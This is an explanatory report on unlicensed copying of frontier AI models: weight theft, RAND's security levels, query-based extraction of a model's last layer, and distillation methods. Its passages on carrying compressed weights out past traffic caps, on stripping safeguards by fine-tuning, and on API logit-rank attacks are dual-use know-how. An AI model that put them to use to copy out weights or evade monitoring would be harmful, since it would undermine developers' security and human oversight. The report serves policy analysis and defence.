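# Governing the Unlicensed Copying and Distillation of Frontier AI Models

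## What can be copied from an AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Copying one, or some of its capabilities, may cost far less. Someone can take the file that holds the model, work out some of the model's internals by querying it, or train another model on its answers. Unlicensed copying, meaning copying without the developer's permission, became a subject of dispute between governments in 2026.

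In September 2026 three American agencies (the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI) accused China-based AI companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The technique at issue is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The ministry described it as neutral and used everywhere, including in the United States. The agencies' advisory, quoted in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), also calls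 distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". The dispute is therefore about who may distill whose models, and by what means.

### From weights to answers

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

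Further training turns the result into something people will pay for. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the responses it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Everything the model learns is stored in one set of numbers, including both its ability to debug code and its tendency to refuse to explain nerve agents.

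Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model with a few smaller components. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the tokenizer (which cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that the network processes), a full description of the architecture (the network's design), and enough code to run the model. A developer who makes the weights and these components available for download has released an open-weight model.

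The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive its responses. These responses can contain more than an answer. Many current models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", before they answer. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, companies typically obscure the full trace from users, and would-be copiers try to obtain it because it shows how the model arrived at its answer. Some APIs have also returned the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens.

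### Three kinds of copying

| Kind of copying | Access the copier needs | What the copier obtains | What stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the weights | The file itself, through an intrusion or an insider | The whole model, to run and to alter | The developer's filters and monitoring; the training data and the know-how for building the next model |
| Extracting parameters through queries | An API that gives away enough about token probabilities | So far, the last layer or its width | Nearly all of the weights |
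| Distilling outputs | An API account, or a collection of someone else's exchanges | Material for training a different model | The weights and architecture; any skill that the collected answers do not show |

Taking the weights is the most complete way to copy a model. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes removing it "non-trivial but possible". A thief who succeeds gets the model's capabilities without assembling the team, doing months of research or paying for training, and can develop the model further. The thief would still lack the training data and the developer's private methods, which are also valuable and which Toner counts as separate secrets. The methods may amount to a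 few sentences that a researcher can carry out of the company in memory.

Attackers can extract far less by querying a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries, up to a mathematical ambiguity that no amount of querying removes. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the final layer is a grid of 32,000 by 8,192 numbers, or about 0.4% of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes one layer deeper, recovering the width of a bottleneck below the last layer in models that have one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that recovering every parameter of a billion-parameter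 model "remains impractical".

In distillation, the copier collects a teacher model's outputs and trains a student model on them. The student keeps its own architecture and weights, and the copier recovers none of the teacher's weights. Distillation can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones, though those researchers already had a model to fine-tune. Toner told the senators that distillation works only as part of a larger training process, where it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases, and that nobody can steal an entire model that way. Distillation also needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art.

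Many authors use "model extraction" for distillation too. Zhao and colleagues, for example, include distillation through an API, along with the recovery of training data and even prompts. The term then covers both a method that recovers a small part of the weights almost exactly and one that recovers none of the weights but possibly much of the model's behaviour. Someone who reads that a frontier model is "vulnerable to extraction" can easily conclude that its weights leak out through the API. In the narrow sense, extraction means only recovering parameters or internal dimensions and does not include distillation.

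### What "unlicensed" can mean

Unlicensed distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher model's developer. Anthropic prefers the term "distillation attack", the Frontier Model Forum prefers "adversarial distillation", and American officials sometimes say "theft". This report uses a more neutral term because each of those implies a particular wrong, and there are at least four possible wrongs.

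Using an AI model to develop a competitor can break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict the training of competing systems without its permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. The article carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

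Copying a model can involve deception, such as a false name or a hidden location. A House committee report treats this deception as a separate wrong from the breach of terms. It objects to people obtaining the benefits of American systems "through deception", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Distillation can infringe a right that exists in law without a contract, such as a trade secret. This is the least settled of the four. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Toner thinks it could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

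Distillation can also go against a state's wishes. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American systems, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The Chinese government encourages distillation to get cheap AI into factories, though Reuters found no document in which it tells companies to distil American models.

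Copying a model can breach a contract without involving deception or a foreign company. Suppose a software company in Ohio opens an OpenAI account in its own name, pays the list price and trains a rival chatbot on the answers. It has probably broken its contract, but it has not lied about who it is and may have infringed no other right. It also falls outside Washington's complaint, which is about companies in China. OpenAI could close the account and perhaps sue, but it could hardly ask for the penalties that officials have in mind for foreign firms that hide their identities.

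Real cases are harder to classify. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Toner says people in the field largely accept academic distillation as long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. It is debatable whether a published experiment on Alibaba's model meets that condition.

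### Safety in the weights and around them

Developers build protections against misuse into both the model's weights and the service they run. Training can give a model a tendency to decline harmful requests. These trained refusals are stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned. Deployment safeguards are part of the company's service and sit outside the weights. They include filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model, filters on the model's responses, monitoring by staff and software for suspicious use, and account bans.

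A thief who takes the weights gets the model's refusals but none of the deployment safeguards. The refusals may not last long, since anyone with the weights can train the model further, including on examples of compliance. People who download open-weight models are in the same position. Developers can ship filters with such a model, but users can trivially disable them and tamper with the model itself at will, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

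It is less obvious whether distilled models keep the original's safeguards, and the industry's statements are unclear on this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". This is necessarily true of deployment safeguards such as account bans, because a model can't acquire them by training on Claude's answers. It is equally true of a model downloaded with the developer's permission. For trained refusals it is an empirical claim, and the post includes no measurement of it. A student model might pick up refusals if the collected answers include some, but it might not if the copier removed them or asked only about code. The copier can also train the model to refuse requests. The Frontier Model Forum is a little more careful, saying in general terms that a copier can replicate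 capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

### Four cases

A laboratory can distil its own model, as Google does to make its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The technique is the same as in any other distillation, but it is not unlicensed in any of the four senses. If the small model fails to inherit some refusals, Google can train them in again, and it can run the same kinds of filters around both models.

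Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its weights, with the developer's permission. This licensed copy may be less safe than an unlicensed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out in its November update that people can use and modify such a model without oversight or control by the original developer. Numerous open-weight models have already been fine-tuned to switch off their safeguards. Even a law that stopped all unlicensed copying would not make these licensed copies safer.

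The third case is harder to classify. A start-up gathers chatbot answers that strangers have posted on the web and trains a model on them. By the technical definition this is distillation, and it is unlicensed because no developer gave permission. Yet the start-up has no account, accepted no terms to get the text and lied to nobody. Read a little more broadly, the definition covers nearly every company, because any company that trains on recent web pages will take in some chatbot text whether it means to or not. Distillation is a matter of degree and of intent, and no agreed threshold separates a distilled model from one trained on ordinary web pages that happen to include chatbot text. This also makes evidence of copying harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which some models show response patterns, and even a claimed identity, strikingly like those of another company's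 model. Deliberate copying would explain the resemblance, but in some cases stray text from the web might explain it too.

Officials and companies usually have in mind a rival that uses thousands of false accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial access from China. It attributed the traffic to them using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, with corroboration from other companies in some cases. If Anthropic is right about the facts, the laboratories broke a contract, practised deception and certainly acted against Washington's wishes. The Chinese ministry, responding to the American allegations generally, denies any infringement of legal rights. The laboratories obtained Claude's answers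 but not its weights.

Much of the argument over copying depends on facts beyond these definitions: how copying happens in practice, how good the evidence is that it has happened on the scale the companies allege, and which of a model's capabilities and refusals carry over to the copy. It also depends on whether rules against copying help or hurt safety. A developer that keeps more of the profit from its models has more money for safety work, but may spend it on something else. Toner, who wants American models better protected, warned the senators that some measures against distillation could hinder legitimate customers or draw resources away from other important threats. Toner also warned that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

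## Taking the weights and reconstructing them from queries

A developer usually keeps more than one copy of a model's weights, and a thief only has to reach the least protected one. The servers that answer customers hold copies, researchers load others for experiments, and training leaves behind intermediate versions. Some copies may be on hardware owned by a cloud company or another partner.

### Who could take the weights

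RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 methods attackers could use to steal model weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems, though mostly not against AI companies.

An insider may already have permission to read the file, or may know who does. The list therefore includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An outside intruder has to get that permission and may start a long way from the target. The attackers who broke into the password company LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

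A third way to steal weights is through partners that host models. Attackers breached Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The second time, they came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the first breach exposed partially built AI models in some cases. Neither article mentions the weights of a closed frontier model, but a developer whose model ran on such a service would depend on the security of the service and its cloud provider as well as its own.

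Once thieves have the weights, running the model is cheap. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thieves also need the architecture, but more employees know it, and the thieves might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. They then have a complete copy, which the developer can't monitor or switch off.

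### Moving a terabyte

The size of the file gives the developer some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Transferring it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, the same transfer takes 1,000 days.

However, a thief can shrink the file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits. It adds that many models consist partly of specialised sub-networks, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

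| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights at 8 bits | 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 500 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | 125 days |

For this reason RAND advises developers to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. It suggests letting researchers run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, while limiting the machine's total output to, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. Another, much looser example would give each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who took over all 50 could remove a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model in ten months.

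A server that answers the public has to send data out all day, so this kind of cap doesn't suit it. RAND proposes letting such a server send only the model's output tokens or their scores.

Anthropic said the protections it activated in May 2025 included limits on outgoing traffic. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits "over time" until removing the weights undetected became very difficult, which implies that the limits were not yet that low.

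The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a disk. It also helps less if the thief already has an encrypted copy and needs only the key, which may be 32 bytes long. RAND describes attacks that read keys from a computer's electromagnetic emissions or power use, though many experts consider these channels far too slow for stealing the weights themselves.

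### RAND's five security levels

RAND's most influential contribution is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level specifies the attackers a system should be able to stop and the measures that RAND, after consulting experts, considered the minimum needed to stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic training for staff |
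| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights by staff, except on isolated machines; two people must approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits on output enforced by hardware; encryption of the weights even while a chip is using them |
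| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of the weights from outside networks, except in production |

The higher levels also call for more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

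The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but at the top levels some believed the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even isolation is imperfect in practice. One expert told RAND that secret government networks with no intended link to the internet still make about 300 unintended connections a year.

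### What level developers have reached

Most large developers have promised to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists weight security among their common components. A promise to add protections as models become more capable is weak evidence of how good the present ones are.

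In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 Standard, part of its own scale of AI Safety Levels, which does not match RAND's numbering. Anthropic said the standard's security measures protect weights against "non-state threat actors". They require two people to authorise sensitive actions and limit which software employees' computers can run. The company said its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. The standard does not cover the threat from some insiders with access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

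Companies' plans for stopping states from stealing weights were less developed. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* identified Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, under a future ASL-4 standard that the post likens to RAND's SL5. The post argued that Anthropic lacked enough of a plan to make this commitment credible, and that Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

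The remaining evidence comes from outside estimates. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". She guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts them at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is an audit, but if they are right, the leading laboratories can resist criminals better than they can resist a foreign intelligence service.

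### Leaks and confirmed thefts

The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came close to GPT-4. RAND counts these as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Both developers had already given the weights to people outside the company, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

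No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two reported breaches that fell short of this. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to the model, but it could not have done the same if the group had copied the weights.

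The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place. According to RAND, most state-backed operations last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Solving for a small model's parameters

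A copier who can't access a model's weights can try to work them out from its answers. For a simple enough model, this takes only school algebra. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) demonstrated this on the machine-learning services of BigML and Amazon, whose APIs returned confidence scores along with predictions.

Suppose a bank uses a model called a logistic regression to predict whether a customer will repay a loan. The model multiplies two facts about the customer, *x*₁ and *x*₂, by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees *p* can undo the squeezing:

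ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

There are three unknowns, so three queries are enough. If a customer with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0 gets a probability of 0.269, then *b* is −1. If changing *x*₁ to 1 raises the probability to 0.731, the left-hand side becomes 1, so *w*₁ must be 2. A third query gives *w*₂ in the same way. The copier now has the bank's model, apart from rounding.

The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that this kind of attack takes one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model. The copier has to know the architecture, but the inputs don't have to be realistic because they are used only to produce equations. The obvious defence is to return less information. If the service returns only a verdict, such as "will repay", the copier can no longer solve for the weights directly. Tramèr and colleagues found that a copier could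 still train a new model on the verdicts, though with less success. This method is closely related to distillation.

### Reading a large model's width from its outputs

A language model is far too complicated to solve in this way, but its last step is simple. By that point the model has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state. The length of the list is the model's width. The model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final normalisation, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Before normalisation, then:

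logits = *W* × hidden state

Carlini and colleagues exploited the shape of the last layer, *W*, which has far more outputs than inputs. In the largest version of LLaMA, it produces 32,000 scores from only 8,192 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Call the two numbers in its hidden state *a* and *b*. Its last layer gives token A the score *a*, token B the score *b*, token C the score *a* + *b* and token D the score 2*a* − *b*. Three prompts might produce these scores:

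| Prompt | Hidden state (invisible to the user) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

A user who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is twice the first row minus the second. Any fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden width. With a real model, the user keeps sending prompts until each new row is a mixture of earlier ones, then counts the rows that were not.

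Computers round their numbers, so the count is slightly imprecise. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models whose widths they could check, and in five cases the recovered width was right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack gave 757 instead of the nominal 768. When they inspected the model, they found that it used only 757 of its dimensions, which its published description did not reveal.

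The copier can also use the same scores to recover a matrix that does the same job as *W* but may contain different numbers. If the toy model doubled every number in its hidden state and halved every number in *W*, its scores would be identical, so the copier could not distinguish the two versions by querying them. The same is true if the model mixed the numbers in its hidden state in more complicated ways and *W* was adjusted to undo the mixing.

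### What it cost, and how the providers responded

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores, but several unintentionally made it possible to reconstruct the full list by combining two features. They reported the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and they let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a setting with legitimate uses such as keeping a model to a required format. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this reconstruction on five of its models.

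| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not run the full attack on the last three models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data they had collected. Another group independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

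OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in ways that resemble defences the researchers had proposed, and the changes block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can stop customers from using the two features in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can add noise to the scores, which makes them somewhat less useful. It can also make a model look wider than it is. The researchers disguised GPT-2 Small as a model of width 1,024 by adding dimensions that carried random noise too faint to affect its answers much.

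### Why the rest of the weights stay hidden

The attack works on the last layer because only one multiplication separates that layer from the scores. Deeper layers pass their results through functions that are not simple multiplications, and the copier does not know those layers' exact inputs or outputs. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending the attack beyond a single layer.

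Researchers have recovered entire neural networks through queries, but only small ones of a simple type. Their methods typically adjust an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. A language model takes tokens as input, and a token can't be adjusted slightly. Commercial models also contain components that these methods can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than the networks that have been recovered.

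Collecting the minimum amount of data needed to reconstruct a model's weights would cost much less than training a frontier model. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, like GPT-4's, each token of an answer can carry at most 17 bits of information, so a terabyte of weights would require at least 480 billion tokens. Those would cost about $2.4 million at RAND's estimate of what a model costs to run, though in practice the copier would need many more tokens because most text is predictable. The copier would still have to solve an enormous set of equations to recover the weights, and nobody knows how to do that. Even so, the experts RAND consulted ranged from calling extraction of the weights very easy to calling it obviously infeasible.

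Later work goes a little further. Many models rescale their hidden states onto a sphere before the last layer, so the scores lie on a stretched version of that sphere. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* explains how fitting this shape reduces the ambiguity in *W* to rotations and reflections. The paper also uses shape to search for a bottleneck one layer down. A curled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a layer may squeeze its information through a few numbers and then spread it across many dimensions. Counting independent answers gives the number of dimensions, but measuring the shape the answers form can reveal how few numbers the information passed through.

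Developers' efforts to save memory may also help copiers. Companies usually store large models with 4 or 8 bits per weight, and of all the matrices consistent with the scores, only one may have entries that fit this format. Finding that matrix is very hard in general, though Carlini and colleagues leave open whether it is hard in every case.

It's not clear that a copier would gain much from any of this. A model's width is a clue to its total size, which companies often keep secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. They distinguish between fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every input, and accuracy, where it only has to match the original's performance on some set of tasks. Most commercial rivals would be satisfied with accuracy, which doesn't require recovering any weights.

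## How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's responses, throws out the bad ones, trains the student on the rest and tests the result. Researchers first developed the method for teachers they owned, so they could see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible answer, whereas a copier working through an API usually sees much less.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

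Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They wanted to shrink models that needed too much computing power to run for large numbers of users.

They started from the idea that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. A classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Training a student model on the label "BMW" alone leaves out the information that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots.

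A good teacher is so confident, however, that these probabilities almost vanish. It might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and numbers that small have very little influence on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's scores by a "temperature" *T* before turning them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

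Here *z*ᵢ is the score for answer *i*, and *p*ᵢ is its probability. *T* is normally 1, and raising it evens the probabilities out. Suppose the teacher gives the three answers scores of 4, 2 and 0:

| Answer | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The student trains at the same raised temperature to match the softened probabilities, then goes back to *T* = 1 for use. If the developer also knows the correct answers, the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) has two parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it like this, in slightly simplified notation:

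loss = *α* *T*² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − *α*) × CE(correct answer, student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. CE, the cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer at *T* = 1. *α* sets the balance between the two. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on CE than on KL. Softening the probabilities weakens their effect on training by a factor of about *T*², so the KL term is multiplied by *T*² to compensate.

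Suppose one student gives the same scores as the teacher and another gives 4 to "BMW", 0 to "garbage truck" and 2 to "carrot". Both give "BMW" a probability of 0.87, so training on labels alone gives both the same cross-entropy loss, 0.14. At *T* = 2, the divergence from the teacher is zero for the first student and 0.155 for the second, and multiplying by *T*² raises the latter to 0.62. Training to reduce this divergence will push the second student to rank "garbage truck" above "carrot".

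Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they tuned a single number in that network on the test images, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities, which indicated which 2s and 8s looked a bit like a 3.

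### When the teacher returns only text

A language model chooses among tokens instead of objects, and it chooses again at every position in its response. The same formulas apply, but the copier needs the teacher's full list of probabilities at each position. The two models also need to share a tokenizer, according to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains small models to operate websites. The strongest closed models usually provide neither the full probabilities nor a shared tokenizer.

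Work on machine translation had already found a way round this. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) runs the teacher over the training sentences and trains the student on the resulting translations in the ordinary way. A copier with an API account can do the same with any kind of text. The student treats each token the teacher wrote as the single correct answer, so distillation becomes supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a model.

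In the BMW example, the student would now see only the word "BMW". A copier could roughly recover the probabilities by asking the same question 100 times and getting "BMW" about 87 times, "garbage truck" about 12 times and "carrot" once or twice. This is infeasible for a response thousands of tokens long, because each token's probabilities depend on all the tokens before it.

The teacher model's text also combines its decisions with its style of phrasing them. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a small student model has to learn both at once and has particular trouble with a frontier model's style.

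Another drawback is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. When it writes on its own, it will make mistakes the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from text unlike any it was trained on. A developer with full access to the teacher can have the student write the text and use the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed-model APIs do not expose the probabilities this requires.

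The loss from having only text may still be small in practice. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared training on sampled text with training on full probabilities across a set of agent tasks. It measured how much of the benefit of in-context learning (putting helpful material in the prompt) the student kept without that material. Students trained on sampled text kept 84.2% on average, and students trained on full probabilities kept 82.0%. This is one experiment, but it suggests that hiding probabilities hinders a copier less than the mathematics implies.

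### Two published examples

Companies rarely disclose how they distil a competitor's model, but two papers describe the method in some detail. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used answers from OpenAI's o1 series. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek owned R1, the teacher model, so nobody disputes its right to use the outputs.

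Both teams chose prompts whose answers they could check. Huang and colleagues started from olympiad-level mathematics problems and dropped those that relied on images, required a proof or had no labelled answer. DeepSeek's final set had 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code. Most of the rest covered general tasks such as writing and translation.

DeepSeek's examples are long, averaging 5,355 tokens each and totaling about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek had pre-trained the model underneath R1 on more than 3,000 times as much text. It put the cost of creating the examples at 5,000 hours of chip time, or $10,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of building the teacher. A developer can also reuse the examples for several students, as DeepSeek did. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that the attraction is being able to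 use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

The name "R1 distillation" is slightly imprecise. An intermediate version of R1 produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples. The other examples drew on the training data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that also wrote some of the reasoning in those examples.

DeepSeek then filtered the reasoning examples. It sampled several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. If a teacher solves a problem on only a quarter of its attempts, eight attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 90% of the time, and the student trains only on correct solutions. Filtering therefore weakens Huang and colleagues' argument that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, because the student imitates the teacher's successes rather than its average attempt.

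DeepSeek fine-tuned each student for two or three passes through the examples. It did no reinforcement learning afterwards, although it expected this would have improved the students substantially. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics student, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, in two stages. They first used solutions that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, to get the student used to the format. They then used their "tens of thousands" of distilled responses.

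The last step is testing, and it's easy to read too much into a result. The mathematics student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, against 12 for o1-preview. The paper's subtitle describes this one-problem difference as surpassing o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was another model, o1-mini, which solved 21. DeepSeek had its students attempt each AIME problem 64 times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck. It also removed training text that shared about ten consecutive words with a test question, though it acknowledged that a reworded question would get through.

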